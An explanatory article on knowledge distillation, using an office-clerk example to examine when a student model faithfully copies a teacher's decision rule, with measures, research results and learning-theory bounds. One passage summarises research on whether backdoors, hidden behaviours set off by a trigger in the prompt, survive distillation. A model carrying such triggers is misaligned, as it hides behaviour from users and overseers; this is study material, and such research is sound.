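# How faithfully a student model copies a teacher's decision rule from its outputs

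## Teachers, students and decision rules

Knowledge distillation is a way of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to move the abilities of a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and credited an earlier version to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Hinton and colleagues thought the idea had been held back because people tend to identify what a model knows with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it hard to see how a model with a different structure could hold the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs instead.

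A decision rule is a mapping from everything the teacher takes into account to what the teacher does. The student never receives the rule itself, only a set of inputs, called the transfer set, and the teacher's output on each one. Training adjusts the student until its own outputs on those inputs are close to the teacher's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) makes the corresponding point about language models, that training on an expert's answers teaches a model to reproduce them but doesn't recover an explicit objective that anyone could inspect.

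The same problem arises in robotics, where it is called behaviour cloning. A model is trained on recordings of a demonstrator, such as a human driver, to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes this as the dominant way to learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. Its formal treatment lets the demonstrator follow any policy, good or bad, so a perfect clone repeats the demonstrator's mistakes.

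Language models bring the two traditions together. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the situation in which the model acts. On this view, a page of a teacher's text records several hundred actions, and training a student on that page is behaviour cloning.

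The inputs can come from different places, though. With an image classifier, the trainer picks the transfer set and runs the teacher on each picture. A demonstrator's recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator got into, so a student driver who drifts towards the verge soon has a view of the road that no recording contains. The same thing happens in text when a student makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation, the subject of Song and Zheng's survey, addresses this by having the student generate text and the teacher provide guidance on it.

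### A clerk with sixteen kinds of request

An office clerk is a convenient example of a teacher because the clerk's whole rule fits in a small table. Each request has four yes/no features: whether it is large, whether it is marked urgent, whether it comes from a new customer, and whether it arrives at the end of the month. That makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of request, and the clerk approves or refuses each. Size describes what the customer is asking for. The other three features are context, meaning circumstances that may or may not change the clerk's answer.

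Suppose the clerk follows one of two rules. The plain rule refuses every large request and approves the rest. The exception rule does the same, except that it approves large requests marked urgent.

| Size | Urgent mark | Kinds of request | Plain rule | Exception rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 4 | Approve | Approve |
| Small | Yes | 4 | Approve | Approve |
| Large | No | 4 | Refuse | Refuse |
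| Large | Yes | 4 | Refuse | Approve |

The two rules give different answers for four of the sixteen kinds of case. Neither rule depends on whether the customer is new or whether it is the end of the month, but a student isn't given that information in advance. Its data consist of four yes-or-no columns and a column of answers, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign "approve" or "refuse" to the sixteen kinds.

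### What the student receives

The clerk's records could take several forms. The simplest is just the action, such as "refuse". A clerk who writes letters leaves a text for each request, which is a long string of actions. If the clerk is a model, its records may include the probability it gave each possible answer before choosing one. An output that gives only the chosen action or text is called a hard output, and one that gives all the probabilities is called a soft output.

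The same loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) serves for both. Write $q(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to action $a$ on input $x$, and $p(a \mid x)$ for the student's. The cross-entropy between them is

$$\ell(x) = -\sum_a q(a \mid x)\,\log p(a \mid x).$$

With a hard output, $q$ is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for everything else, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave that action. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, point out that the rest of the set-up is the same in both cases. The most basic form of behaviour cloning uses a cruder loss, the share of recorded steps on which the student's action differs from the demonstrator's. But Foster and colleagues note that the logarithmic loss is ubiquitous in practice and is also the basis of ordinary language-model training.

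Suppose the teacher is a less steady clerk, who refuses a certain kind of request with probability 0.8 and approves it with probability 0.2, and a half-trained student gives 0.6 and 0.4. With the soft output and natural logarithms, the loss is −(0.8 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4), or about 0.592. The lowest possible loss is about 0.500, which the student reaches by giving exactly 0.8 and 0.2. This minimum is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, a measure of how undecided the teacher is. The remaining 0.092 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the student's mismatch with the teacher.

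If the student instead receives a hard output, a single record that reads "refuse", its loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.511. Reducing that loss pushes the probability of refusal towards 1, well past the clerk's 0.8. A record that reads "approve" gives a loss of 0.916 and pushes the probability the other way. Over a long run of records in the clerk's own proportions, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 0.916, which is again 0.592. The student can therefore learn the same thing from enough hard outputs as from a single soft one, but a small number may not be enough. In ten records, the most likely count is eight refusals, but the chance of getting exactly eight is only about 30%. All of this assumes that the records are sampled according to the clerk's probabilities. If the clerk always writes down the likelier answer, the student can't recover the 0.2 from any number of records.

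Soft outputs also give the student information about answers the teacher did not choose. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier looking at a picture of a BMW will hardly ever answer "garbage truck", but it gives that answer a far higher probability than "carrot". They tested how much a student can learn from this information on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by removing every 3 from the transfer set. The student could still learn from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. When the researchers raised the student's bias for "3", a single number added to its score for that answer, it misread only 14. They chose the increase that gave the best test score, so the second figure slightly overstates how well the method works. But a student trained on hard outputs could not have matched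 even the first figure, because it would have had no examples of the answer "3".

When a teacher is nearly certain, the probabilities that carry these hints are too small to affect the loss. The teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Hinton and colleagues therefore worked with the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by a number above 1, called the temperature, before converting them flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones affect the loss.

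For language models, the soft version is called logit distillation, and it trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The hard version, sequence distillation, trains the student on text the teacher has produced. Kim and Rush introduced sequence distillation for machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training sentences, and trained the student on those translations. They searched for the teacher's most probable translation of each sentence, so the training data left out the probabilities of the alternatives. A single translation shows very little of what the teacher might have written. In their German–English experiments, the translation found by the simplest search had on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The students still translated well, and a much smaller network roughly matched the full system.

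Access to the teacher often determines which outputs a student can train on. The companies behind the most capable closed models let outsiders send prompts and get text back. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation under those conditions, describes training on the returned text as the standard approach. A company that owns the teacher can also use the teacher's probabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the student on 256 sampled entries for each token, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. This gives the student far more information than one sampled token would, but far less than the full distribution.

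### What "consistent" can mean

People who call a teacher's behaviour consistent may mean any of three properties, and a rule can have any one of them without the other two.

Consistency is best defined as determinism, meaning that a teacher responds the same way whenever both the request and the context are the same. Suppose a clerk works from a printed sheet with an answer for each of the sixteen kinds of request, and someone had filled in the sheet by tossing a coin for each line. The clerk is perfectly consistent, but the answers to large requests almost certainly vary with the urgent mark, the customer and the date, and the rule probably can't be described much more briefly than by copying out the sheet.

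Context-insensitivity means that a request gets the same response whatever the circumstances or, if the teacher is partly random, the same odds of each response. For example, a clerk in a larger office might handle a thousand different forms, each with its own chance of approval listed in a long, irregular table. The clerk decides by drawing a random number, regardless of who is asking or when. This clerk is context-insensitive, but the answers are unpredictable and hard to summarise.

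A rule is simpler the more briefly it can be described. A simple rule can still depend on context and give different answers to identical requests, as "toss a coin for urgent requests and refuse the others" does. A rule's simplicity also depends on the terms available to describe it. "Refuse every large request" is a short rule for a student whose input includes a column for size, but a longer one for a student that has to work out size from the wording of a letter.

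Both of the clerk's main rules are deterministic, so a context-sensitive rule can be fully consistent. But the exception rule differs from the plain rule both in depending on context and in having an extra condition. If it proved harder to copy, either difference could be the cause. A rule that approves urgent requests and refuses all others would help separate the two, because it depends on context but is as short as the plain rule.

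Real teachers often follow context-sensitive rules. Wiliński and colleagues had a large language model, GPT-5.1, write separate demonstrations for adults and for children, then trained one small model to serve both audiences, on the premise that the same prompt should get a different answer depending on who is asking. The intended audience was part of the student's input, like the urgent mark in the clerk's office.

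### The claim about fixed behaviour

Fidelity is how closely a student matches its teacher on a stated set of inputs, by a stated measure. One might expect a student to copy behaviour that ignores context more faithfully than behaviour that changes with it. For example, every large request in a plain-rule clerk's records shows the same rule. In an exception-rule clerk's records, only the large urgent requests show the exception, and there may be few or none of them.

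The nearest published statement, in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. The paper compares knowledge that teachers had picked up from test questions with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. It concludes that broad properties of a teacher can survive training on sampled text, while sparse conditional ones depend more on the form of distillation and on whether the trigger appears in the data. This conclusion concerns rare exceptions, but much context-sensitive behaviour isn't rare.

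If the general claim held, it would affect much of current practice. Google DeepMind trained all the Gemma 3 models with distillation, and its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training. Mansurov and colleagues also list DeepSeek-R1, whose developers distilled its reasoning into smaller models, and the Qwen3 family. Many of the behaviours that developers care most about are conditional, such as answering an adult and a child differently. A student that kept the general habit but lost the condition could look fine on average. In the clerk's office, a student that learned the plain rule from an exception-rule teacher would agree with the teacher on 12 of the 16 kinds. If large urgent requests made up 2% of the post, the student would agree with the teacher on 98% of it, and all the errors would affect the customers for whom the exception exists.

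The same loss would be welcome to someone worried about backdoors, since distillation would remove hidden triggers, although Mansurov and colleagues warn against relying on it for that. A developer who believed the claim would also have a reason to give the teacher the plain rule, because the student would be more likely to copy it accurately. The teacher would then turn away large urgent requests that deserved approval.

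## Matching a teacher's outputs and sharing its rule

A student that has learned the plain rule can agree on 98% of the post with a clerk who follows the exception rule. Whether that makes it a faithful copy depends on which of at least four possible meanings of "faithful" is used, each harder to satisfy or to check than the one before.

Agreement on the transfer set is the easiest kind of faithfulness to achieve, because a student could reach it by memorising the answers. Agreement on new inputs of the same kind is harder. A student trained on a clerk's answers to customer requests would have to answer next month's requests as the clerk would, although the mix of requests stays the same. Agreement on inputs of a different kind means that the student still answers like the clerk after the mix changes, for example because the office takes over another branch's customers. Reliance on the same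 features is the most demanding kind, because the student's answer must depend on the same properties of the request as the clerk's answer, and in the same way.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers mostly use two measures, and either one works on any set of inputs. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the teacher and the student have the same likeliest answer. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, as before, and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

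$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_a q(a \mid x_i) = \arg\max_a p(a \mid x_i)\Big\}.$$

Each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Average KL divergence takes all the probabilities into account:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_a q(a \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid x_i)}{p(a \mid x_i)}.$$

It is zero only if the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher on every input.

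Top-1 agreement and KL divergence can rank students differently. For example, the clerk refuses a certain kind of request with probability 0.8. A student that refuses it with probability 0.99 has the same most likely answer, so its top-1 agreement on that kind is perfect, but its KL divergence is 0.429. A student that refuses with probability 0.49 has the wrong most likely answer, but its KL divergence is only 0.205. KL divergence heavily penalises the overconfident student for almost never approving requests that the clerk approves one time in five.

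Neither measure identifies the rule a student learned. Suppose the clerk follows the exception rule, refusing large requests unless they are urgent, and the records cover a period when every small request happened to be marked urgent and no large one was. One student learns from these records to refuse large requests and approve the rest, while another learns to approve urgent requests and refuse the rest.

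| Request | Kinds | In the records | Clerk | Size student | Urgency student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, urgent | 4 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Large, not urgent | 4 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Small, not urgent | 4 | No | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Large, urgent | 4 | No | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

Both students agree with the clerk on every record, and will continue to as long as the post keeps the same pattern. If all sixteen kinds become equally common, each student will agree with the clerk on 12 of them, or 75%. Neither student has the clerk's rule, and they disagree with each other on eight kinds even though their scores are the same in both cases.

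Changing a single feature distinguishes them. If only the urgent mark is added to or removed from a request, the clerk's answer changes when the request is large and stays the same when it is small. The size student's answer never changes, and the urgency student's always does. An input altered in this way is called a counterfactual.

### How closely classifiers match their teachers

Most research on distillation has judged it by the student's accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) separated fidelity from generalisation, which is how well the student predicts the right answer on new inputs of the same kind. They measured fidelity with the two formulas above. In their main experiments, the students learned only from the teacher's soft outputs, not from the true labels.

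In their easiest experiment, distillation worked as people expect. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and it misclassified about 15% of the test digits. A student with the same structure learned from the teacher's outputs on 60,000 digits and up to about 698,000 more handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test digits, so it must have reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

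Matching the teacher was harder on photographs. Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 network to match the outputs of another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The student and teacher chose the same class for fewer than 80% of the test pictures, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. The student had enough capacity to copy the teacher perfectly, since the two networks had the same architecture and could have had the same parameters.

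| Test inputs | Teacher | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | One small network | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | One ResNet-20 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Five ResNet-56 networks | Up to 86% |
| ImageNet photographs | One ResNet-50 | 85.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | Five ResNet-50 networks | 88.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | One text classifier | 86.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | Five text classifiers | 90.8% |

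When a teacher consists of several networks, its output is the average of their probabilities. Such teachers were easier to match than single networks, which is a little surprising because one student has to copy five models. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging smooths out the probabilities of unlikely answers.

Fidelity and accuracy could also move in opposite directions. When both teacher and student were ResNet-56 networks, a student trained on a small transfer set was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher fully. As the transfer set grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher combined three networks and was more accurate than any student, closer copying slightly improved the student's accuracy.

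Agreement rates also need a baseline. Two models that are right 75% and 95% of the time agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. To get a baseline, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student by the same procedure from a different teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. In many cases it agreed nearly as often as the student trained to copy that teacher. Much of an 85% agreement rate may therefore come from both models classifying the same images correctly.

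### Data, training and size

A student can disagree with its teacher on new pictures because the transfer set doesn't determine how to classify them, or because training never found parameters that fit even the transfer set. Stanton and colleagues tested both explanations.

The researchers first varied the data, training students of a five-network teacher on pictures they had flipped, rotated, recoloured or blended together. Blending pairs of pictures worked best, producing 86% agreement with the teacher, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Random noise and unrelated images lowered agreement.

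Reusing the teacher's training images may also have caused the poor match. To test this, the researchers split CIFAR-100 in half, trained teachers on one half, and collected the teachers' outputs on either half or on both. Students trained with new images matched their teachers more faithfully than students trained with reused ones, but they were less accurate. Even the best agreement between student and teacher was only about 85%.

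They also found that ResNet-56 students trained with crops and flips matched their teachers almost perfectly on the transfer set itself. Agreement fell to 95% for a single teacher when 50,000 synthetic images were added, and to 60% when rotations, vertical flips and colour changes were combined. Yet students trained on that combination agreed with the teacher on test images more often than some students that had fitted their own transfer sets better. More varied data give the student more information about the teacher's rule but are harder to fit.

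To see why fitting was so hard, Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-20, as both teacher and student. The student matched the teacher on 79% of the training pictures after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student at a blend of random parameters and the teacher's final ones. When the teacher's parameters made up 25% of the blend, training still ended in a poor solution, but at 37.5%, agreement reached nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial parameters did not measurably change agreement.

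Stanton and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of optimisation was a root cause of low fidelity. The ResNet-20 results support this well. But the ResNet-56 students that matched their teachers' most likely answer on almost every ordinary training picture still disagreed with them on many test pictures. The training examples seem not to have determined how the students would answer on new pictures, so the choice of data must also be partly responsible.

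All these students were large enough to copy their teachers. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) studied students that might not be, keeping the student fixed and varying the teacher. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a narrow 28-layer student disagreed with its teacher on 4.05% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide, and on 4.81% when it was eight times as wide. For a 16-layer student, the figures were 6.32% and 7.01%. Bigger teachers were more accurate, but beyond a certain teacher size, their students became less accurate. Cho and Hariharan attributed this to the small student lacking the capacity to match the large teacher's solution. Distilling through a medium-sized network didn't help, but stopping the teacher's training early did.

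Their evidence for the capacity explanation is mixed. The differences are under one percentage point, and on the training images the 16-layer student disagreed with its largest teacher no more than with its smallest. For ImageNet they compared distillation losses instead. With standard distillation the loss was highest for the smallest teacher, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, although it rose with the teacher's size when they stopped distillation early. As they define it, this loss is a cross-entropy, so it includes the teacher's own entropy, which can differ between teachers.

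A more extreme experiment gives stronger evidence that a student can be too small to copy its teacher. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained networks to tell jets that began with a top quark from background jets. Jets are the sprays of particles that come out of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The teacher had 2.1 million parameters, and one student had only 1,237. Measured by KL divergence, distillation left this student as far from the teacher as the same network trained without a teacher. With about 16,000 parameters, the student did move closer. A student of a different design got a little closer with only 1,763 parameters, so the point at which copying fails depends on architecture as well as size.

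### Copying the teacher and doing the task

Even a perfect copy has the teacher's faults. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, studied this in a mathematical model with three parties: the true task $t_0$, a teacher $t$ and a student $s$, all simple neural networks. The true task depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent, and a single number sets how strong that factor is. They compare two errors, averaged over inputs:

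$$E_{ts} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)^2\big], \qquad E_{t_0 s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-s)^2\big].$$

Distillation reduces the imitation error, which is distinct from the student's error on the true task. Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the missing factor leaves the imitation error unchanged, which makes sense because the student never sees the true task. The error on the true task rises, and it rises faster when the task is more complex.

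The company might want to refuse customers with unpaid bills, but the clerk never checks the billing system. A student could match the clerk's decision on every request and still approve customers the company wanted to refuse.

Hara and Hino propose using the gap between imitation error and true error as a diagnostic. If imitation error is low and true error is high, a larger student won't help, but a better teacher might. If both are high, the student may be too small. The diagnostic requires the right answers for at least some inputs, which a developer who relies on a teacher for labels may not have.

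Hara and Hino contrast their result with older models in which the teacher's errors are random. In those models, a student can end up closer to the truth than its teacher because the errors average out over many examples. More data won't remove errors that arise because the teacher consistently ignores something.

The jet experiments provide some evidence from real teachers. Agarwal and colleagues distilled each of six teachers into each of five students of about 200,000 parameters, and also trained each student without a teacher. Their loss gave the teacher's soft outputs a weight of 0.7 and the true labels a weight of 0.3, so the students could correct some of the teacher's errors. Distillation lowered the KL divergence in all 30 teacher-student pairs, by more than half on average.

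To compare mistakes, the researchers set each network's threshold so that it accepted half of the genuine top-quark jets, then checked which background jets it also accepted. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. The strongest teacher accepted roughly 300 background jets. One student accepted 211 of these when trained alone and 235 when distilled. The 211 is so high evidently because most networks accept some of the same background jets. But that shared difficulty can't explain why, when two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did.

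The inherited mistakes cost little. Among the background jets that the strongest teacher correctly rejected, the same student's errors fell from 303 to 100.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the jets by how much probability the teacher gave to the right answer. Where this probability was highest, every student already agreed with the teacher. On the harder jets, distillation nearly always helped. The exception was the hardest tenth of the top-quark jets, about half of which the teacher got wrong. On these, the student trained without distillation did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes, an effect that an average over all the jets would not show.

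### Which features the student uses

Shared mistakes are indirect evidence of a shared rule. A more direct test changes one property of an input at a time, like the urgent mark, and checks whether the teacher and the student respond alike. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, turn this into a definition. Suppose a process $g$ produces each input from a list of properties $z$, and let $I$ be some of those properties. A model $f$ uses $I$ on that input if

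$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ that has the same values as } z \text{ on } I.$$

In other words, the output stays the same however the other properties change. Wu and colleagues call $I$ a mechanism, and they count distillation as successful if the student's outputs match the teacher's as the properties vary.

They tested this with artificial pictures that could contain three clues to the right class: a photograph, an image of a garment, and the position of a box of scrambled pixels. The teacher's and student's pictures could contain different clues. If both sets contained the box, the student learned to use it with nearly perfect accuracy and learned less from the photograph. The teacher had the same weakness, so the student had copied it faithfully.

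But a student could also learn to use a clue that its teacher had never used. This happened when the box indicated the class in both the teacher's and the student's sets, while the garment indicated it only in the student's. The teacher used the box to answer correctly. The garment also predicted those answers, so the student learned to read the class from the garment too.

In another experiment, the input was a string of ones and zeros, and the right answer depended on whether a particular group of digits contained an odd number of ones. The teacher had learned this rule. The experiment varied the share of the student's examples in which an easier pair of digits also gave away the answer. When the pair did so in every example, the student never learned the harder rule. In all the other conditions it did, though more slowly as the share increased. When both rules fit every example, the data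 can't distinguish them, so the student's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

Wu and colleagues also tried two other training methods. One trains the student to match how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the input, which sped up learning of the harder rule. The other aligns the two networks' internal representations. It gave the closest match by KL divergence on the artificial pictures, but lowered accuracy by around 40% in some cases. They warn that these effects depend on the type of data and shouldn't be taken as general.

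Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether students keep a teacher's tendency to reason for longer about problems that people find hard. They compared the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with six students trained on its reasoning text and with the six models those students started from. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of reasoning length with the logarithm of human reaction times on arithmetic, logic and everyday inference problems.

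The correlation was 0.640 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.534 for the starting models and 0.341 for the students. The students still solved more problems than the starting models, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7%. The teacher solved 97.2%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the teacher's long-windedness but did not learn when to think longer. They say the students multiply the length of their original answers by about 2.4, whatever the difficulty. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to the logarithms and leaves the correlation unchanged. Something less regular must have caused the correlation to fall.

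They also counted only the reasoning for the students, but the whole response for the starting models. When they compared each model's pattern of effort with DeepSeek-R1's, the students scored 0.32 and the starting models 0.39, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.09). The safest reading is that distillation improved the answers without bringing the pattern of effort any closer to the teacher's. The length of the reasoning is visible in the text, so this is a mismatch in outputs that a score for final answers misses.

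Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, looked inside the students instead. The students assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, which often involves choosing between similar codes. To measure the role of attention heads, the components of a language model that draw on earlier parts of the text as it writes the next token, Saha Roy found the 40 heads with the most influence on such a choice. He recorded their outputs on one patient's summary and inserted them while the model was processing another patient's summary. The score is the share of the original choice that this restores, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as all the heads together restore.

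For the student SmolLM3-3B, the score was 0.416 before training. Ordinary distillation on the teacher's reasoning raised it to 0.476 or 0.532, depending on the numerical precision used in training. When Saha Roy added a loss that made the student attend to the same stretches of text as the teacher at decision points, the score reached 0.771, compared with 0.847 for the teacher. At matched precision, Saha Roy detected no difference in how well students trained with and without the added loss assigned the codes. Students with similar task scores can therefore differ a good deal internally.

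However, this student was very bad at the task. Its accuracy was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 with either method, which left little room for a difference to show. A better student, Qwen3-4B, gained much less from the extra loss, from 0.839 to 0.872. The measure also captures how much a choice depends on a few heads, which is different from whether those heads work as the teacher's do, and Saha Roy doesn't claim that the student has copied the teacher's method. When Saha Roy deleted the passages that human coders had marked as evidence, the students trained with the extra loss were hardly more affected than the others. One would expect a clearer effect if they had come to depend more on that evidence.

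### Whether only the outputs matter

If the student and the clerk gave the same answer to every possible request, it would be hard to argue that the features matter, because the customer would receive the same approval or refusal however the student arrived at it. Even Wu and colleagues' definition refers only to outputs, so two models that agree on every input use the same features by that definition. Checking all sixteen kinds is easy in the office, but nobody can check every text that a language model might receive, so in practice the argument is about agreement on a sample.

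For some purposes, testing the student on a sample is enough. Physicists who sort jets have labelled examples and a clear measure of success. If future jets resemble those examples, they can judge the student by its results and needn't care whether it uses the teacher's features. They may not even want high fidelity, since a student that departs from its teacher is sometimes more accurate.

The argument fails when the inputs are likely to change. The two students have identical records until the post changes. Then the size student starts turning away large urgent requests, and the urgency student starts turning away small ordinary ones. A manager who knew which feature each student used could predict those errors.

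Matching outputs is also not enough when people use the student to learn about the teacher. Stanton and colleagues mention work that distils large medical models into simpler ones to see how they reach a diagnosis. A simple student that reached the same diagnoses from different signs would give doctors a false account of the larger model. Someone who has to justify a single decision, such as the code on a patient's record, also needs to know what it was based on, which can't be learned from a good average score.

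A useful test of whether a student has copied a context-sensitive rule presents the same request in different contexts and reports agreement separately for the cases in which the teacher's answer changes. The rule differs from one that ignores context only in those cases, so a random sample of requests is not enough. The test does not require a full account of the student's features.

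## When outputs are enough to determine the rule

Testing a student on all sixteen kinds of request is enough to check whether it has the clerk's rule. But the student had to learn from whatever the clerk's records contained, and those records determine the rule only if no other rule would have produced them.

Let $H$ be the set of rules the student is prepared to consider, and suppose the teacher is deterministic. After $n$ records, each an input $x_i$ with the teacher's answer $y_i$, the rules still in play are

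$$V_n = \{\,h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \ \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n\,\}.$$

The candidate rules that fit every recorded output of the teacher form what learning theorists call the version space. A new record can remove rules from this set but never add any. The teacher's rule is identifiable when it is the only one left.

If the student considers every possible rule for the clerk, $H$ has 65,536 members. The first record of each new kind eliminates the half of the remaining rules that give the other answer. Records covering 10 of the 16 kinds leave 2⁶ = 64 rules, one for each way of filling in the six missing answers. A thousand more records of the same ten kinds would still leave 64. For any kind the student hasn't seen, 32 of those rules approve and 32 refuse, so the records don't help the student predict the clerk's answer.

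A student that considers fewer rules can do better. Suppose it assumes that the clerk's rule depends on at most two of the four features. Only 70 rules fit that description: 2 that ignore every feature, 8 that use one and 60 that use two. Both the plain rule and the exception rule are among them. Now take the misleading records from before, in which every small request was urgent and no large one was. They cover eight kinds, which leaves 256 rules in the full set but only four in the smaller one:

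- refuse large requests
- refuse requests that are not urgent
- refuse only requests that are large and not urgent
- approve only requests that are small and urgent

The teacher's approval of one small ordinary request and one large urgent request then rules out every candidate except the exception rule. So this student can identify the rule from ten kinds of request, while the student that considers every possible rule still has 64 candidates.

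The records are the same in both cases, so the difference in the result comes from the assumption. If the clerk's rule actually uses three features, the student may learn, with high confidence, a wrong rule that fits every record.

### How many records are enough

A student can also stop while several rules still fit the records and accept any one of them. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of records after which such a rule probably agrees with the teacher most of the time. The result assumes that $H$ is finite and contains the teacher's rule, that the teacher is deterministic, and that the records are independent draws from the ordinary mix of requests.

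Call a rule bad if it disagrees with the teacher on a share of at least $\varepsilon$ of that mix. A bad rule gives the teacher's answer on one random record with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and on all $n$ records with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every record is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep that chance to at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

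$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the clerk, $\ln 65{,}536$ is about 11.09. To be 95% sure of more than 95% agreement, the student needs (11.09 + 3.00)/0.05 records, or 282. The student that considers only 70 rules needs 145. Cutting the number of candidate rules by a factor of more than 900 only roughly halves the records needed, because that requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

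The bound guarantees agreement on typical inputs, but the student may still have the wrong rule. The plain-rule student is wrong only on the 2% of the post that is large and urgent, which is well within the 5% allowance. In practice, 282 records would contain five or six large urgent requests, so the student would probably learn something about the exception. But these requests come in four kinds, depending on the customer and the date. If each kind makes up 0.5% of the post, there is about a two in three chance that at least one kind is missing from the records, and the student that considers every rule then has to guess the answer for that kind.

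The bound applies to recovery when $\varepsilon$ is set to the share of the rarest kind, because a single wrong entry in the table then makes a rule bad. If the rarest kind is 0.5% of the post, the bound gives 2,818 records. This is loose, since about 1,150 records already give a 95% chance of seeing all sixteen kinds. If some kind never arrives in the post, no number of records is enough.

Neither approach helps much with a language model. There are too many possible inputs for anyone to see them all, and too many candidate rules for the bound to be useful. A student with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so the bound requires roughly 220 billion records to reach the same 95%. Networks often do well with far fewer, so training must favour some of the rules that fit the records over others.

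### What a record reveals

If the teacher is deterministic, one recorded answer to an input shows how it always answers that input. If its answers vary, what the student can learn depends on what the record contains. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, compared three kinds of record for a teacher with $S$ possible inputs and $A$ possible answers. Their student makes no assumptions about how inputs are related, so it learns each one separately. They measured error by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's probabilities), averaged over inputs.

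| Each record contains | Best achievable worst-case error, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| The input and one sampled answer | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ |
| The same, plus the teacher's probability for that answer | $SA/n$ |
| The same, plus the probabilities of all the other answers | $S/n$ |

Halving the error takes four times as many records with sampled answers alone, but only twice as many with either of the richer forms. Once a student has the full probabilities for an input, it has nothing more to learn about that input, so all its remaining error comes from inputs missing from the records. The last line therefore does not depend on the number of possible answers, which greatly reduces the records needed when the answers are the tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

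These are worst cases. Zhao and Zhu also show that the error from sampled answers can shrink like $1/n$ when the teacher is nearly deterministic. Such a teacher's hard outputs are therefore almost as informative as its soft ones, whether or not its rule depends on context.

Weighting each record's loss by the probability of the sampled answer biases the student. Likely answers already appear more often in the records, so the weighting counts their probability twice, and the student converges on the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. For the clerk who refuses 80% of the time, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, so the student ends up refusing 94% of the time. More records don't correct the error. Zhao and Zhu remove the bias by using a squared-error loss on the logits instead.

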